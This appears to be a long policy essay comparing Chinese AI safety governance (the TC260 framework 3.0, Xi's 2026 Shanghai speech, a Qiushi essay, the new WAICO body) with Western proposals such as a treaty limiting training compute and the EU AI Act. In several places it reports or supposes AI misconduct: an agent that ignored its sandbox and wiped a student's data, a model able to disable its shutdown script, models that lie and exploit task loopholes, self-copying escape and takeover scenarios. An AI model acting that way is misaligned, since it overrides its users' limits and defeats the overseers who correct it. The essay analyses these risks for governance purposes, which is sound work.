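TC260 gives agents much more space in version 3.0, with a section on them and a nine-page appendix on managing their risks, the longest of the three appendices. The section covers agents that have too many permissions, misunderstand what a user wants, rely on tools that an attacker has tampered with, or act on corrupted memories. According to Wen, the emphasis on agents grew because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so its mistakes now reach the physical world.

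Li Xinling's report describes an ordinary case of such a failure. A student of Tsinghua professor Xu Ke asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky experiments. The agent tried it on the student's own computer instead and wiped all the data. Wei Tao, the head of technical security at Ant Group, said at the same conference that security people worry about agents being clever but naive and very easily misled, never about how wicked they are.

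Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks, and version 3.0 keeps it. The grade depends on how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for and how widely. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in version 2.0 rather high-level and bureaucratic, but TC260 intended regulators in each sector to adapt it. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state-run CCTV News, version 3.0 puts more emphasis on matching the safeguards to the grade.

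How a regulator combines the three factors could change which systems it rates as riskiest. Suppose it scored each factor from 1 to 5 and added the scores. A tax office's chatbot might score 3 for intelligence, 4 for purpose and 4 for scale, for a total of 11. An unreleased model of exceptional ability might score 5 for intelligence but only 1 for each of the others, since nobody uses it yet, for a total of 7. If the regulator instead went by each system's highest single score, the unreleased model would rate as riskier. The second method is safer for catastrophic risk, because a model can escape before it has any customers.

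### Development comes first

TC260's stated priorities still put development ahead of safety, although its language about danger has become stronger and loss of control has become more prominent in its catalogue of risks since 2024. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting the innovation and development of AI the "first priority", and in the same sentence it makes preventing risks the starting point and the goal of governance. It used almost the same pair of phrases in 2024.

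Wen denies that the two aims have to conflict. In a longer version of the *News 1+1* interview, he recommends a "dynamic balance" in which riskier projects face stricter safeguards and safer ones face lighter rules. He says innovation without safety can do so much damage that it hardly counts as effective innovation. This approach works for a company that can make its product safe at a reasonable cost, but it doesn't help much when the only safe choice is not to build the product and its rivals are already building theirs.

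The principles in version 3.0 could be read as putting development first except when human survival is threatened. TC260 promises timely measures against such threats, but the principles include no rule for which aim prevails when the evidence of a threat is uncertain, as it usually will be before a catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice. They also thought that the growing technical detail might be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety.

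### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's speech of July 17, 2026 has much more political weight than the Framework but much less detail. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), the official English text, devotes one main paragraph to risk. In it, Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should take its inherent and secondary risks seriously. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

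According to Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but was discussing future technologies in general. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi made safety the second of his four main points, whereas leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it briefly in a list.

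Xi did not mention extinction, superintelligence or machines that deceive people. He ended the paragraph on risk by opposing those who overstretch national security in AI and put one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials often make this complaint about American export controls. The paragraph can therefore be cited as evidence of alarm or of ordinary diplomacy, depending on whether the beginning or the end is quoted.

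The speech clearly influenced other documents. Xi began with four questions, including "How to get along with thinking machines?", and two months later TC260 presented version 3.0 as part of the search for answers. Version 3.0's new principle on loss of control repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, as does the November *Qiushi* essay. The three texts can't count as three separate judgments that AI must remain under human control, because two of them copied the speech. The later texts' additions to Xi's wording are better evidence of their writers' own views.

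### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a *Qiushi* essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, a writer using the name Qing Yuan (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that there may even be major risks that "threaten human survival". The essay describes the same self-improvement as TC260's preface, but at great speed and with a much worse possible outcome.

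Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, as LessWrong reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). On November 27, eleven days after the essay appeared online, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version that kept the sentence on survival, so its inclusion was not an editor's mistake.

The sentence is only a small part of a long essay, and it comes after fake recordings of politicians, attacks on the water and electricity systems of several cities, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan also spends much of the essay on the gap between rich and poor countries and on unnamed states that form exclusive clubs. The essay's proposals are milder than its warnings. Qing Yuan says countries should draw safety red lines that nobody may cross, but should start by cooperating on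 less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

Qing Yuan argues that rivals need to build trust before they can tackle harder problems. That is sensible if they have time, but it is hard to reconcile with a warning that models are already slipping out of control. Sheehan therefore seems right about the strength of the language, but the essay offers little evidence that Beijing has a plan to match it.

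In June 2026 the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* printed a very different view in an article by Yang Jianlei. The article is part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a group of essays on what people need as AI grows stronger. Yang treats the panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. He writes that AI is a production tool without consciousness or values of its own, and that China should seize the opportunity it offers. Qing Yuan's essay appeared five months later in the more important journal, so it may reflect a change of mind. The difference may equally show that the Party lets its writers disagree somewhat on a question it hasn't settled.

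### What officials mean by control

Arcesati does not think Xi's words prove a concern with alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. She finds one hint in his distinction between inherent and secondary risks, since worry about inherent risks could mean worry about models that behave unpredictably. But she also considers an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's top theory journal, which, taken at face value, indicates that the Party is leaning toward a broader idea of control, in which people keep their own judgment and power as they come to rely on AI.

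Under this broader idea, even an AI that does everything its users ask could cause a loss of control. For example, a city's officials might follow an AI's advice for so many years that none of them could run the city without it. An engineer testing the system for deception would find nothing wrong. Western writers on AI risk have similar worries, but Arcesati notes that international debates, especially Western ones, put more emphasis on existential danger from superintelligence.

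Documents published after her comments strengthen the case that Xi meant alignment. In version 3.0, TC260 uses the word "alignment" (*duiqi*) and lists insufficient alignment in training as an inherent risk because it leaves a model unable to absorb safety rules. Qing Yuan's phrase about goals that depart from human expectations describes the same problem. These texts come from a standards committee and an essayist, so they don't prove what Xi meant in July, but they make it hard to argue that Chinese officials have no concept of misalignment.

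Control also still has a political meaning. The inherent risks in version 3.0 include attackers tricking a model into producing illegal information, which in China can include political criticism. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI "could escape human—and therefore the party's—control". That fear seems the best explanation of why the different meanings appear side by side. An official who wants the Party to stay in charge has reason to fear a model that resists human control, a population that lets machines think for it, and a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects, and can use the same word for all three.

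The tests regulators require would show which meaning they put first in practice. So far, the compulsory standards put political content first. A requirement that developers prove they can shut down a model that resists would suggest a priority on alignment.

### Which rules bind a developer

The Framework is not directly binding. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the first version as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard, and Wen said much the same of version 3.0. He added that regulators can use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A Chinese company can therefore ignore the document without breaking a rule, but it may have to explain why the next time it needs an approval.

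The Framework's guidance can also become technical standards and binding rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of the standards on labeling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster than the US.

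The most serious dangers appear mostly in official documents without legal force. The rules that already bind developers deal mainly with other subjects. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main motive for these rules is to control politically sensitive content, while privacy, discrimination and effects on workers are secondary concerns. Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, as modest.

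This may change. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. If the standards cover the whole cycle, they could apply during training, when a dangerous model may first become able to escape. But the announcement imposes no duties, and a future law might focus on content, as the existing rules do.

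Xi and TC260 also both want emergency response systems, and CCTV News reports that companies are to have procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems. Such plans help when a hospital's AI fails and doctors can go back to paper. They offer less protection against a model that has copied itself to thousands of computers, because the response begins too late to contain it.

Testing has gaps too. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News that the new system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and regulators' inspections. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data center, admitted that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

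### No stated point at which training must stop

The official texts are least specific about when a developer has to stop. In 2024 TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no figure, and a registered developer could keep training. Qing Yuan mentions safety red lines but does not specify any. Xi set no limit on capability in his speech, and none of the five principles in version 3.0 specifies an ability that a model must not acquire.

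A speaker at the conference described in Li Xinling's report came closer with "four nots". Under these rules, an AI may plan its work but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not expand them, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. An inspector could check at least some of these, for instance by looking at who signed off on an upgrade. But the rules restrict only what the AI may decide, so a company's managers could approve one upgrade after another, however powerful the model became.

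Suppose a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can disable the script meant to shut it down. TC260's catalogue would help the developer recognize the danger, and the principles would require timely measures. The developer could defend either ending the training or repairing the script and continuing under those principles. If a rival were two months behind, the developer would probably repair the script and continue.

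## How Chinese official documents describe an international order for AI

Chinese officials have been clearer about which countries should help govern AI than about when a developer must stop training. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organization. A year later, Xi restated the position in his Shanghai speech, the day after the organization's founding members signed its agreement.

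### Equal rights and sovereignty

A collection of Chinese commentaries, *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), reprints the Initiative with a rough English translation. The Initiative proposes that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, so a one-party state has the same claim as a democracy. It therefore opposes drawing lines by ideology, forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and using monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to break supply chains. American controls on chip exports fit this description, though the Initiative names no country.

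A good argument supports this position. A country with no AI industry has to live with a technology it did not help design, and has little reason to obey rules written by states that are trying to stop it from catching up.

An equal right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with limits on the most dangerous kinds. If the United States and China each kept one very powerful model and every other country agreed not to build one, the arrangement would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons. A poorer country could cite the Initiative to object to such an arrangement. A ban that also applied to the United States and China would treat states equally, although countries that had not yet caught up might still object. The Initiative calls on major powers to be cautious about military AI but does not limit the right to develop AI.

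It is stricter about sovereignty. Anyone who supplies AI to another country must obey that country's laws, and nobody may use a technological lead to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. These rules cover harm from exported products, but not from a model that escapes from a laboratory and damages countries that never bought it.

Lang Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in the same collection that AI policy is a matter for each sovereign state, and also that global governance needs a unified standard. The Initiative would move from separate national policies to a unified standard through broad participation, consensus and gradual progress. But if decisions require consensus, the state building the most dangerous system can block the rule that would stop it.

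Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Party's information controls are built into Chinese models and spread with them around the world. If so, some Chinese exports may break China's own rule against manipulating opinion abroad. The importing government might not complain, though, because the rule protects its sovereignty rather than its citizens' access to information. The rough translation of the Initiative uses the phrase "respect for human rights and interests", which sounds more liberal than the original. The Chinese phrase, *renlei quanyi*, means the rights and interests of humanity, while the usual term for human rights is *renquan*.

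### The United Nations and poorer countries

The Initiative supports discussion within the United Nations of an international institution to coordinate AI development, security and governance. China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, so the Initiative was still current policy after two years.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the Action Plan's six principles as benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Xinhua's English version of the plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also calls AI an "international public good". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's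 use does not diminish for others, such as a lighthouse. A model that a company keeps on its own servers does not fit this definition, but an open-weight model comes closer, and Xi called in Shanghai for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

In the same speech he asked countries to practice "true multilateralism", recognize the "important role" of the United Nations and agree on a consensus-based framework soon. He also wanted to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". He offered 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, cooperation centers with six regional and multilateral groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training comes to seven or eight places per country each year if about 130 developing countries share it. The centers could matter more, depending on how much computing power and money China puts into them.

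Many governments share China's preference for putting development ahead of risk, so its position also offers them something they want. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments put building their countries' capacity first.

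China's official objection to "overstretching" national security may become awkward. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its own most advanced models. Chinese officials could defend such controls as a safety measure rather than a malicious attempt to hold others back. But American officials also defend their chip controls on security grounds, so each side would have to judge the other's motives.

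### What WAICO is

Governments signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest official account of the agreement's terms and describes an independent intergovernmental organization, with its seat in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

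The ministry counts 29 founding members, though reports differ on whether China is one of them or a thirtieth. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela joined from Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia from Europe. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brings the total to 37 if the ministry's 29 includes China.

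The countries absent from WAICO include the United States, every member of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a commentary from a Hungarian university, attributes India's absence to Pakistan's membership and to India's interest in European-style regulation. India has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes a consultant who sees WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica. Thailand did not join WAICO either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony.

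WAICO's powers are much less clear than its membership. Two days after the signing, Ludovika noted that the public still could not read the agreement, and in August Thome (2026) wrote in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little was known about the organization. The trade publication Developing Telecoms reports in *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* that the agreement sets no conditions about members' values or systems of government. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, order a developer to stop or punish a member.

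Guey and colleagues tried to place WAICO on a map of fifteen AI governance bodies and documents before the signing. They scored how much each one emphasizes certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 Initiative combined membership open to every state with a strong lean toward sovereignty and development. However, the formula treats safety and development as opposites, so a body with full marks on all five principles would score 3 − 2 = 1, the same as a body that cared only about development. The score therefore shows that WAICO's founders stressed development more than risk, but not how much they cared about risk.

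Guey and colleagues also predicted that the members would be mainly developing countries, that the agreement would contain no values test, and that the membership would overlap little with that of the Western-led Global Partnership on AI. The first prediction has held, and so has the second if Developing Telecoms is right about the agreement. The third has mostly held among the countries named in news reports, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups.

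### Whether WAICO has a role in catastrophic risk

WAICO has no known task specific to catastrophic risk. One of its three aims is for AI to be "safe," but the published descriptions mention neither loss of control nor AI-assisted weapons. Alvin Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, calls WAICO an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative" for developing countries. He found Chinese regulators mainly concerned with controlling information and thought they would give little support to proposals about loss of control. He saw more promise in cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

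Graylin wrote before TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework and before *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival, so he may have underestimated official interest in loss of control. Beijing's interest still doesn't give WAICO a mandate to address it. If WAICO does take up the subject, it will most likely do so through technical standards. If its members adopted a common test of whether a model shuts down when ordered to, and refused to buy models that failed, developers would have a commercial reason to build models that pass.

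Such a test would apply to American companies only through their sales in member countries. China is the only member with leading AI developers, and WAICO cannot end a race between China and the United States while the United States is not a member. WAICO could still help a small country find out whether the model running its power grid is safe.

### António Guterres's welcome and two doubts

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and says that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) goes further, saying that the foreign speakers as a group, including Guterres, hoped WAICO would play an important role. Ludovika,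 however, reports that he avoided explicitly endorsing WAICO.

His words fit the more cautious account. Calling an organization a natural development explains where it came from, and his remark about a handful of countries applies to any body that one powerful state dominates. He also had his own UN process to protect. The Initiative had proposed discussing an institution inside the UN, but China then built one outside it, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Whether WAICO will supplement the UN or compete with it is now part of a wider dispute over which forum should govern AI.

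Kendra Schaefer, in the same DigiChina forum as Arcesati, regards WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most, since many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes this one is gaining support. Eight more countries have since signed, but they do not broaden the range much, because none belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

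Johanna Costigan doubts China's sincerity. She finds it increasingly hard to accept China's claim to be a developing country, and she sees no sign in the documents that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, yet Costigan can hardly imagine Beijing supporting the Taiwanese model.

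Chinese officials would reply that Taiwan is part of China, so a promise to respect other countries does not apply to it. That follows from their premise, but the promise then depends on who counts as a country. The official order offers equality to recognized states, so a people without one is excluded.

### Proverbs and a garden

Xi's speech sounds traditional in places, though few of its phrases come from the classics. He said that it takes more than one string to make music and more than one tree to make a forest, which he introduced as a common saying in China. The part about the tree dates back at least to the Han dynasty writer Cui Yin, but Xi used it as a proverb, and its message of cooperation would suit almost any foreign policy.

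Xi went on to say that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo. The symphony is a European form, but the *Zuozhuan* contains a similar image, in which Yan Ying asks who would listen to zithers that all played a single note. Yan Ying was defending a minister's right to contradict his ruler, while Xi was recommending that countries work together, so the resemblance does not make Xi's speech a statement of Confucian harmony.

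The garden of civilizations is a modern image that Xi had used before, including when he launched the Global Civilization Initiative in 2023. His wish that "the beauty of each civilization is appreciated and shared" seems to echo a maxim that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong coined in 1990. Fei recommended appreciating one's own culture and those of others, and his maxim ends in *tianxia datong*, "great unity under heaven". The English text of the speech leaves out this ending, which is the only part of the maxim that mentions tianxia. *Datong* is the name the "Liyun" chapter gives to the age when the world belonged to all.

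Near the end, Xi quoted a line from the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, which records a Han dynasty debate over state monopolies. The line, about a wise man adapting to changes, recommends flexible policy and has nothing to do with world order.

### The Five Principles, Marx and the developing world

The doctrine's operative principles are much more recent. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, proposed the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence to an Indian delegation in 1953, and the two countries wrote them into an agreement on Tibet the next year. The principles are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The Initiative uses the same four characters for "equality and mutual benefit" (*pingdeng huli*) and the same language about internal affairs. This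 shared wording is much stronger evidence that the Initiative draws on the Five Principles than a general similarity in outlook would be. India, which helped launch the Five Principles, is not in the organization that China has built partly on their language.

Solidarity among developing countries dates from the same period. At the Bandung Conference of 1955, Asian and African governments, many of them newly independent, met without the colonial powers and called for equality between nations. Xi's warning about a new historical injustice belongs to this tradition. He presents AI as something that rich countries might monopolize, as they once monopolized industry, and puts China on the side of the countries that would lose.

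Marxism is harder to find in the AI texts. Party theorists connect "community with a shared future for humanity" to Marx's hope for an association of free individuals, and in a 2018 speech Xi linked it to Marx's account of world history. The Initiative's complaint about technological monopolies is also consistent with Leninism, but many liberal economists object to monopolies too. And the official order for AI consists entirely of states, which Marx expected to disappear along with class rule.

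The WAICO agreement also draws on a more recent source, the Belt and Road slogan "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits." The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at a Belt and Road forum, uses the same phrase in Chinese.

"Community with a shared future" began as a phrase for relations across the Taiwan Strait. In 2007 Hu Jintao told a Party congress that people on the two sides formed a community of common destiny. At the next congress, in 2012, he applied the idea to all humanity, and Xi Jinping made it the central phrase of his foreign policy. The Party added it to its constitution in 2017, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018. The Chinese word *mingyun* means "destiny", but official translators later replaced "common destiny" with "shared future", which sounds less fatalistic in English.

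### Whether the community is tianxia under another name

Zhao published *The Tianxia System* in 2005, before Hu used the phrase, so the book could have influenced him. Both ideas reject blocs and include everyone, at least in principle, and neither requires shared values for entry. Xi's objection to placing one country's security above that of others is close to Zhao's view that safety has to be mutual. "Win-win" resembles Confucian improvement, under which one party gains only if all do, but Xi doesn't treat it as a test that a policy could fail.

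The differences concern who has the final authority:

| | **Official doctrine** | **Zhao's tianxia system** |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic unit** | The sovereign state | The world as a whole |
| **Highest authority** | None above the state without its consent | A world institution for world-scale problems |
| **United Nations** | Has an important role | Too weak, because its members hold the power |
| **Decisions** | Consensus among governments | A public vote, which experts can veto |

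The decisive difference between Zhao's theory and Xi's doctrine is sovereignty. Zhao's world constitution would have authority over states on dangers such as AI. In a speech in Geneva in January 2017, the fullest statement of his doctrine, Xi called sovereign equality the most important norm between states and traced it to the Peace of Westphalia, the European settlement of 1648. Because the Chinese government rests its doctrine on a settlement that Zhao is trying to move beyond, it has not adopted his theory, even if it uses some of the same words.

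WAICO is weak evidence that the official doctrine revives the old tianxia, with China at the center, rather than Zhao's version. Its seat is in Shanghai, foreign ministers traveled there to sign, and China provides training places and weather systems in return for goodwill. But a rich country's generosity to poorer ones looks much the same whether or not the donor has hierarchy in mind. The World Bank has its seat in Washington and has made loans for decades, and American influence there can be explained without tianxia.

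WAICO's voting rules would be better evidence for or against the comparison with the old empire, but none of the published accounts describes them. If China had a permanent veto or appointed the organization's head, critics could point to a formal hierarchy, though many Western-led bodies have one too. The comparison would fail if each member had one vote and China accepted decisions it disliked.

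The UN Charter, which Chinese officials promise to uphold, allows for one authority above the state, the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or military action against a threat to peace, and a runaway AI could count as one. But China and the United States, the two countries most likely to have a dangerous AI project, can each veto the Council's resolutions and so block action against projects within their borders.

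## Western views of AI risk and of who should govern it

Western governments and companies disagree with one another about AI at least as much as they disagree with China. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes a UN Security Council meeting on AI held on September 23, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, and he and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted the world to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures.

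Most Western proposals start from a fear of extinction, a concern for individual rights, or a belief that democracies must lead:

| | **Fear of extinction** | **Individual rights** | **Democratic leadership** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst outcome** | Humanity dies out or permanently loses control | People suffer grave harm and nobody answers for it | Authoritarian states gain a lasting lead |
| **Who may act** | The United States and China, with as many others as possible | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The United States and its allies |
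| **What a state gives up** | The right to train powerful models | Some secrecy, and some freedom to set its own standards | Sales of advanced chips to rivals |
| **International body** | An inspection agency | A network of regulators | A coalition of allies |

### Preventing extinction before anything else

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has published one of the most detailed plans for preventing human extinction from AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that AI could also lead to wars, mass unemployment or new biological weapons, but that humanity would probably survive those. Its main concern is an AI capable enough to take power from humans permanently. Such an AI might kill everyone deliberately, or as a side effect of pursuing some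 other goal.

Many experts, they write, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. The usual way to weigh such a risk is by expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people then counts the same as 820 million certain deaths. Delaying AI would also lose lives. Suppose a 20-year halt in AI development held back medical advances that would have saved six million people a year, or 120 million in all. By expected value, the halt would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

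This is consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results. Longtermists, who think that shaping the far future is a moral priority, also count everyone who might live later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because the survivors could rebuild and many more generations could follow. If those generations count, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies enormous sacrifices. This reasoning is weak when the probabilities are guesses, since a small invented number can then justify almost anything. But the case for a halt doesn't depend on longtermism, because the 820 million people in the calculation are alive today.

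The risk would be easier to accept if developers could show that a model was safe, but Scher and colleagues argue that they can't. A model's behavior comes from hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers set during training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a model's reasons from these numbers or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also haven't stopped models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. These are easier problems, and the hardest may appear only in models too powerful for anyone to correct.

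These are good reasons to think nobody can guarantee safety, but they don't establish the 10% figure. A model that lies about finishing a task is still far from being able to overthrow humanity. Some researchers hope AI will do the missing safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

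Their treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want the restriction because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, which has been falling about threefold a year. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit. After four more years at that rate of decline, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days, using 1/81 of the computing.

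Members would deny chips to states outside the treaty, could impose sanctions on them, and could disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those measures failed. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Its membership reflects where the leading developers are, but is hard to reconcile with the equal voice that Chinese officials promise every country. The council would also approve surprise inspections, so either member could apparently block one on its own territory, though the other could still monitor it with satellites and spies.

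### An agency modeled on nuclear inspection

The usual model for a body to enforce such a treaty is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain through which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the agency's role. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. An AI agency could similarly offer safe AI services to countries that open their data centers to inspectors.

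The nuclear bargain has always been unequal, and it depends on consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that states without nuclear weapons have long contested it, and that the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, is voluntary. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might also be unable to determine what a state has, because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment but have no equivalent measurements for AI capabilities.

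*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that although a trained model is intangible, developing one at the frontier takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which inspectors can look for. That is why Scher and colleagues want to track chips. Tracking helps much less once a dangerous model exists, because a copy can fit on a hard drive.

The same work cites assessments that the IAEA has been remarkably successful, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four failures in half a century may be a good record, given that none of these states has so far used its weapons. An agency overseeing AI with the same record would have failed if a single superintelligence could end human life.

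### Rights, law and accountable developers

In 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lifting the ban should require "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement. A strict consequentialist would lift the ban as soon as the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. Requiring public support makes more sense if the ban also rests on a different kind of reason, that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent.

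The European Union's AI Act is the main law that starts from individual rights. It bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organization rates people by their behavior and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The ban applies even if the scoring reduces crime, a benefit that a consequentialist would weigh. The ban is close to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and to the liberal belief, dating back to John Locke, that governments exist to protect rights and must obey the law themselves.

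"Systemic risk" in the Act covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, so mass discrimination can count as well as loss of control. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of that level, so the EU regulates models that the treaty would prohibit.

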